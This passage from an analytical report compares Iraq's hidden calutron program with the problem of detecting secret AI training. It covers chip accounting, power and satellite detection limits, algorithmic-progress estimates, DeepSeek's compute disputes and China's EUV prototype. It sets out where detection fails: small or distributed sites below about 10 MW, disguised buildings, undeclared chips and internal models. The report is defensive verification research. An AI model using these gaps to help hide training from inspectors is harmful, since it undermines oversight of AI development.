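Two of Epoch AI's other figures support this reading. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it described as around 5 percent of the total, so the total must be about 20 million. It also says that 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million, close to the 1.12 million in the table. The unaccounted million could therefore be a much smaller number of newer, faster chips.

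The figures also seem to describe the stock of chips at about the end of 2025. Epoch AI published its ownership data in April 2026, and in January its total had been just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice the supposed remainder.

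Epoch AI estimates the total of 15.7 million chips mainly from the makers' revenue and average prices. It then divides them among the large buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, rather than by tracing chips to their owners, and puts the rest under "Other".

Most of "Other" probably has an innocent explanation. According to Epoch AI, it includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that run their own models. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data centers. That is enough to power about 650,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or almost a fifth of the category.

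But a million is a poor upper limit, because it is a small difference between large estimates. The error Epoch AI corrected in April was in the "Other" category and was as large as the whole remainder. The Chinese figure in the table leaves out smuggled chips, so they are presumably counted either under "Other" or under whoever resold them. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips alone would exceed a million.

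If the million unaccounted-for chips were all at one site, it would need 1,000 to 1,500 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be very hard to hide. But the chips could also be split among ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. A cluster of 100,000 H100s as efficient as Meta's could do in about nine days what Meta's cluster did in 54. Chip accounting can therefore rule out a secret project with a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it can't rule out one large enough to train a leading 2024 model.

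Chip accounting still has an advantage over the accounting in Iraq. Inspectors who weighed Iraq's melted rotor steel in 1992 could compare the weight only with Iraq's own declaration, which left out 17 tonnes. The chip total comes mostly from the sellers, so a buyer cannot shrink it by not reporting its purchases.

### Electricity

Published estimates of the power needed to run 100,000 H100s range from 100 MW to about 150 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rule of 10 MW per 10,000 chips, which gives 100 MW. Teague and colleagues calculate 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the servers and network. Epoch AI says a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 70 MW of chips would need about 140 MW in total. About 130 MW is a reasonable middle figure.

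The substation at Tarmiya could supply 175 MW, enough to run about 135,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or more than 115,000 at 1.5 kilowatts. American analysts had images of the site but thought it might be a missile or centrifuge factory. Analysts may therefore fail to recognize what a site is for, even when its power supply is big enough for a very large AI cluster.

Tarmiya was also using only a small part of that supply. The transformers for its eight working separators could deliver about 15 MW, enough for 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. An AI cluster would probably use a larger share of its power supply, because the chips are expensive to leave idle and lose value as better ones appear.

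A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which could run more than 50,000 H100s. An analyst with electricity records would have a list of candidates, but would need other evidence to tell which were data centers.

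Getting the records is difficult because the electricity company has to cooperate. A site can also generate its own power, but its generators may be visible. Aerial photographs taken in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, although the company had been seeking permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

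### Satellite and infrared images

The turbines are one example in FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines what commercial satellites can show about large data centers. In images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, analysts can usually pick out substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with large round fans. In 1990 such images came mostly from governments' own satellites. Today anyone can buy them, with prices starting at about $15 per square kilometer. Imaging all of Iraq once at that price would cost less than $7 million, though sharper images would cost more.

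Images work best when analysts already know where to look. In October 2024, Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was still going up in August.

An image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows only storage units and two fenced construction yards, with no sign of a data center. FAS concludes that satellite images are much better for tracking construction than for finding undiscovered data centers or monitoring what happens inside finished ones.

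Analysts can estimate a site's power use by counting its cooling units in images. At Colossus this method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW for 200,000 chips. Using only the images and the power needed per chip, an analyst would have estimated between 130,000 and 330,000 chips. That range is narrow enough to distinguish Colossus from a site with 10,000 chips, but the owner could add 50,000 undeclared chips and stay well within it.

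Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two specialists in computing infrastructure, argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. FAS considers this too conservative, because even a broad estimate helps in checking a company's claims. The Colossus range partly supports both views, since it is precise enough to reveal a gross lie about the size of a site but not to serve as an inventory.

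Infrared images could show whether a site is running, since a cluster that uses 130 MW releases about 130 MW of heat. The thermal sensor on the Landsat 8 satellite has a resolution of 100 meters, so one pixel covers about as much ground as Tarmiya's main hall. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, has a resolution of 3.5 meters and works at night. A busy AI cluster, unlike Tarmiya, would be warm almost all the time. But a steelworks is warm too, so heat is better evidence of how active a site is than of what it makes.

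### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how easily outsiders could find data centers of different sizes. The table gives their estimates for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Outward signs | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 | Good |
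| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container, with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | Very low |

The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their counts were probably too low because they lacked information on Chinese sites and on many sites that companies run for themselves. The study gives no count for 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the range there runs from the upper end of one estimate to the upper end of the other.

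Concealment makes a cluster of any size less likely to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but that outsiders could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that there is little research on concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than public studies show.

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single piece of work, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no other sites below 10 MW, so the program might have recognized one of 5 or 8 MW, and four failures are too few to show where detection begins to fail.

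Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, a fifth the size of Tarmiya's main hall. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is a good clue. But at that rate, a region with a million buildings of that size would have 30,000 with cooling towers. Few of those towers would be big enough for 10 MW, but an analyst would still want sales records or an informant to narrow the search.

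Epoch AI's public search, which covered only large sites, has located data centers with about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. At the start of the air war, American planners had two of the 21 Iraqi nuclear facilities on their list, or about 10 percent. The shares are similar, but Epoch AI can calculate how much it is missing because the chip makers' sales provide a total. The planners had no such total and could not tell from their list that most of the facilities were missing.

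### Would a large secret project be found?

Rahman (2026) gives the most confident answer in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writing that the largest data centers cannot be hidden because they use too much power and space. Tarmiya complicates this view because analysts saw the site and did not know what it was. Analysts are better prepared today because they know what data centers look like and are searching for them, whereas nobody in 1990 was searching for calutrons. Rahman's claim is therefore plausible for a site that looks like a data center, but less so for one that looks like something else.

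Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect secret data centers to be hard to detect and would rather track the chips from the factory onward. Their argument holds even if satellites improve, because a government that knew where every chip was would not need to search for hidden buildings.

Rahman shares some of this concern. He is confident about large single sites, but argues that developers may be able to spread a training run over many small ones that power records and satellite images would not reveal. This is less efficient than training in one place, and it could be harder in practice than he estimates, because his results come from a simulation that extends published experiments to larger scales. Spreading out also doesn't reduce the number of chips a project needs. Rahman therefore recommends chip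 tracking, checks of financial records and protection for whistleblowers.

Unusual locations seem a smaller worry. Teague and colleagues concluded that a government could use underwater data centers for a large secret training run only at great cost, mainly because the equipment needs a lot of hands-on maintenance. Satellites would also have a good chance of spotting the construction. The team considers underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely. Iraq similarly put its largest enrichment plants in ordinary-looking factory halls.

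### Where the comparison with Iraq breaks down

Outsiders looking for hidden AI work have several advantages over the analysts of 1990. They can watch a handful of chip makers, buy satellite images and study many known data centers to learn what one looks like. Journalists, residents and researchers can also help, as they did in Memphis.

A calutron plant in Iraq would have been alarming as soon as someone identified it, because the country had no convincing civilian need for one. Data centers, on the other hand, are common and legal almost everywhere, so identifying one is not enough to establish that it is doing hidden work. The same chips, power and cooling can be used to answer customers' questions one month and train a secret model the next.

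Uranium particles can reveal past enrichment, but AI chips carry no comparable trace of the models they have trained unless someone has arranged in advance to record what the chips do.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to chip use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. A secret project could likewise run on chips that appear in every public count, in a building whose location is publicly known. Iraq did something similar in its early work at Tuwaitha, where it tested separators on a site that inspectors visited twice a year.

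Chips are also much easier to move than Iraq's magnets, some of which weighed more than 50 tons. A few trucks could carry thousands of AI chips, so an old inventory would be weak evidence of where they are now. The chips would still need power and cooling at a new site, which limits how often a project could move without losing working time.

### Proposals for inspecting AI sites

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that nuclear safeguards designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that the shock of Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen those safeguards. For AI, he proposes that countries declare their chips and that inspectors check both the chips and their built-in monitoring features.

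Baker is cautiously optimistic, partly because the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. But a violation that was never detected would not appear in that record. He also counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat, so the systems have rarely been tested.

Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin with simple methods, such as visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. This is close to what the IAEA did with Iraq's reactor fuel. It would have the same weakness, because inspectors could miss any chips a country left out of its first declaration unless they could compare the declaration with the chipmakers' sales.

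The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones. Nuclear safeguards had the same imbalance before 1991. One practical reason is that inspectors can design a procedure for a site they know about, but they need leads to find unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. That search would become less important as the old chips wore out or became outdated.

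*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centers as separate from checking how known ones are used. For both tasks it suggests whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, alongside technical monitoring of the chips. It regards satellite images as a less robust supplement. Iraq's case supports this ranking, since the images of Tarmiya became much more useful once a defector had explained what the plant was for. The case also shows the risk of depending on people, because nobody inside the electromagnetic program seems to have told a foreign government about it until after the war.

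Baker suggests starting with an incomplete inspection system, provided its legal powers would let governments close the gaps quickly when they wanted to. This is realistic, because governments are unlikely to accept very intrusive inspections at the outset. But the IAEA had the power to demand special inspections before 1991 and never used it in Iraq. An AI inspectorate with similar powers would also need governments to share their suspicions with it, and enough political support to act on them before it had proof.

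## Hidden AI capability that physical traces do not show

An inspector who counted the separators at Tarmiya and knew their beam current could have worked out the most HEU the plant could make in a year. Counting the chips in a data center gives no comparable limit on how good a model its owner can train. The chips limit how many calculations a developer can do, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number, and they can keep a finished model secret.

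### Better models from the same chips

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a developer needs each year to train a model of a given ability. The term is slightly misleading, because the measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years C chips can do as much as

E = C × gᵗ

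chips could have done with the original methods. With a 3-fold yearly gain, 10,000 chips do the work of 90,000 after two years. With a 6-fold gain, they do the work of 360,000.

The 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the standard work on the subject. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The 6-fold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

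ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of calculations in training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The computing needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

That result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. The three families imply yearly gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

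Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI looked at how quickly later models matched earlier models' scores with less computing, and expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI warns that this kind of analysis often relies on only a few models and has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

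| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | What 10,000 chips equal after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper cited by MIRI | The main stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 90,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of ability | 6-fold | 360,000 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 1 million |
| MIRI | Catching up with abilities others have reached | 20-fold | 4 million |

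The same gains shrink the site a hidden project needs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s drew about 21 MW, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per chip. After two years of 3-fold yearly gains, a developer could train an equally good model in the same time with about 1,800 chips and 2.4 MW. With 6-fold yearly gains, it would need about 455 chips and 0.6 MW. Satellite searches become unreliable somewhere below 10 MW. As these requirements fall, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

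However, a secret project with a fixed number of chips might not get the full gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from developers using more computing. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing in a tiny training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Such improvements help most when training runs keep growing, and the computing used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year.

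Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but points out that the experiments were far smaller than real training runs. It also notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training computing, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Developers can get some of that data from an existing model's output, and training a new model on it is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the computing.

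A hidden project that could copy published methods or distill somebody else's model might progress quickly on old chips. A project that had to invent everything itself would find this harder. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research that found the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and test.

Outsiders can allow for public methods, so the main danger is a method that a developer keeps secret. A developer six months ahead of public methods would get 1.7 times as much from its chips as outsiders assumed if methods improve 3-fold a year, and 2.4 times as much if they improve 6-fold. A factor of 2.4 is about as large as the uncertainty in estimating the number of chips at Colossus from satellite images. With a one-year lead, secret methods would cause a larger error than the chip count.

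### How much computing did DeepSeek use?

In early 2025 outsiders disagreed publicly about the computing power of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with export controls. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The report noted that this total excluded earlier research and experiments.

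*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed no better. Some people found a gap that large hard to believe, and their doubts spread after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through problems step by step and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said the widely reported figure of $6 million was wrong as a measure of what DeepSeek's model had cost. They believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They also noted that DeepSeek had not published the amount of computing used for R1, and suspected that this figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek had publicly suggested.

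Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* found no evidence that DeepSeek underreported its costs. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter (an adjustable setting the model uses at any one time) for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The cluster could have done this in 55 days at only 23 percent of its maximum speed. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, which is also close to DeepSeek's figure.

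Both sides could be right, because they were mostly measuring different things. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training would have used 0.6 percent of that. Treating the published run as DeepSeek's whole capacity would have missed about 96 percent of its chips, while estimating V3's training cost from the size of the fleet would have given a figure that was far too high. Iraq's large purchases of centrifuge materials made a similar overestimate easy to make.

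For R1, the outside estimates seem to have been too high. Epoch AI put the extra training at about $1 million. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures that add up to about 147,000 chip-hours, or less than $300,000 at the same price per chip-hour. If DeepSeek's own numbers are right, Patel and colleagues were wrong to read DeepSeek's earlier silence as a sign of a very large training run. They may still have been right about the fleet, which nobody can check from these figures.

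Secrecy had little to do with the public surprise at DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024 and had published some of the main ones by the middle of that year. Specialists were already following the company.

### Models that stay inside the company

R1 also shows how much a model can improve without any change to the building. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, V3 scored 39 percent and R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, scored 80 percent. The extra training took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as training V3, and the cluster that trained V3 could have done it in three days.

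A developer can use a model before releasing it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series. DeepSeek had not yet released R1 itself, and outsiders knew about this use only because the company chose to disclose it.

Another developer could keep its best model for internal work such as writing code, running experiments or producing training data. From outside, this would look like ordinary data center activity. The developer's released products would still improve, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was a hidden model, better data or more staff. If the internal model sped up research, the developer's methods would also get further ahead of the public ones that outsiders use in their estimates.

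Chips still set some limits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" rather than money. A developer with few chips could train a strong model in secret but would struggle to run many copies of it at once.

### A secret machine in Shenzhen

Outsiders can also learn late about a very large physical project. In April 2025 Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. He had good reason to think so. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019, and ASML had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Analysts expected China to need about a decade to catch up.

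China had already built a prototype EUV machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Two people familiar with the project said a team of former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The team used parts from older ASML machines, and intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying.

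Fouquet may still be right. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, five years after he spoke. In 2026, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* still described the prototype as years from production. Outsiders therefore missed how far China had got, but they have not clearly misjudged when it will finish. In January 1991, Tarmiya was likewise further along than outsiders knew, but unfinished.

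The evidence is also limited, because Reuters relied on anonymous sources and Western governments may have known more than Fouquet or the analysts did. The news came from people rather than from images of the building, and the case still makes it harder to assume that a project of this size would become public quickly.

### What people and publications can reveal

Recruitment is probably one of the earliest signs of a hidden project. Before the report on the Shenzhen machine, a Chinese optics institute was openly offering "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers, and a team led by a former ASML specialist had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Outsiders could have concluded from this that China was working hard on EUV, but not that it had a machine.

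Analysts of AI could likewise notice that well-known researchers had stopped publishing or moved to an obscure employer, but they would have to guess what those people were doing. American agencies guessed wrong in 2002 about the staff of a planned Iraqi magnet factory. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, while five include whistleblower protection.

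Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and staff interviews are likely to work for many kinds of agreement. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider within a year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody talks that year is 22 percent if 150 people know (about the size of DeepSeek's staff in early 2025) and 82 percent if only 20 do.

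The assumption of independence matters most in a dictatorship, where everyone fears the same punishment. Iraq's program employed thousands of people, but apparently none of them told a foreign government about the calutrons before the war. Analysts who took a lack of AI whistleblowers as proof that nothing was hidden would repeat the error of 1990. Letting staff report privately, and protecting them and their families, would make silence somewhat more informative.

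When someone does talk, the listener has to separate what they saw from what they inferred. The claims attributed to the engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 were right about the calutrons but not about their output. A technician at a data center could know that thousands of chips had run one job for two months without knowing what the resulting model could do. Several articles based on press leaks may also depend on one person, the same risk that the President's daily briefings on Iraq carried.

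Published results are better evidence than physical traces of what a developer can do, especially when outsiders can test the model, but they show only the minimum. Treating a company's best public model as its best model would repeat the JIC's mistake about centrifuges.

Published results can also make a model look better than it is. DeepSeek reports scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 tests, and o1 beats R1 on six of them, so Patel and colleagues went too far when they accused DeepSeek of leaving out tests on which R1 did not lead. Epoch AI still suspects some bias, because companies choose which results to publish.

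An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company and tests its models before release, could avoid many of these problems. But the evaluator sees only the models that the company provides. The IAEA's prewar inspections of Tuwaitha had the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart say that it is similarly hard in AI to make sure that the right model is being tested, and that the tests themselves are still immature.

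Evaluators would therefore need the right to ask what else the company has trained. They could check the answer by making the company account for its chip-hours and by rerunning a sample of the work it declares. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because with a fleet of 50,000 chips, a 1 percent error in a year's records could hide a training run as large as V3's.

Even with all this evidence, outsiders could not prove that a developer had no better model. An analyst who suspected one could always attribute the lack of any sign of it to secrecy, as American analysts did with Iraq in 2002. The wide range of estimates for algorithmic progress makes such a suspicion easy to maintain. Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year means that the same chips could do 4 to 2,500 times as much after two years. An analyst who relies on the top of that range should have specific evidence for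 it, such as a result that known methods cannot explain.

### Companies that want to be noticed

Commercial AI developers usually want people to know what they have built, which weakens the whole comparison with Iraq's weapons program. An impressive model attracts customers, investors and new staff, whereas Iraq had no reason to announce a working calutron. DeepSeek published R1's design and the model itself, so anyone with enough computing power could examine it. Employees of private companies can also resign, join a competitor and talk to journalists, which Iraqi engineers could not safely do.

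Secrecy in commercial AI will probably not last as long as it did in Iraq, because a company that hid its best model for years would give up a great deal of revenue, and competitors might release something better in the meantime. Companies are also more likely to exaggerate their capabilities than to stay silent about them, so overestimation, the error made about Iraq in 2002, may be more common than underestimation.

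Companies advertise results more readily than methods. Epoch AI notes that a modest amount of training on R1's written reasoning was enough to make a base model reason well, which could explain why OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning secret. A company may also delay announcing a model if it is more valuable for internal research than as a product, or if an announcement would bring regulation.

The objection is much weaker for a project run by a government. Former ASML engineers joined the Shenzhen project under false names, and the organizers told them that nobody outside could know they were there. At Huawei, which helps coordinate the wider effort, staff on chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and managers keep the teams apart. Reuters still learned of the prototype, but only several months after it was finished. Iraq's experience is therefore more relevant to a state that takes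 over AI developers, or sets up its own, than to companies competing for customers.
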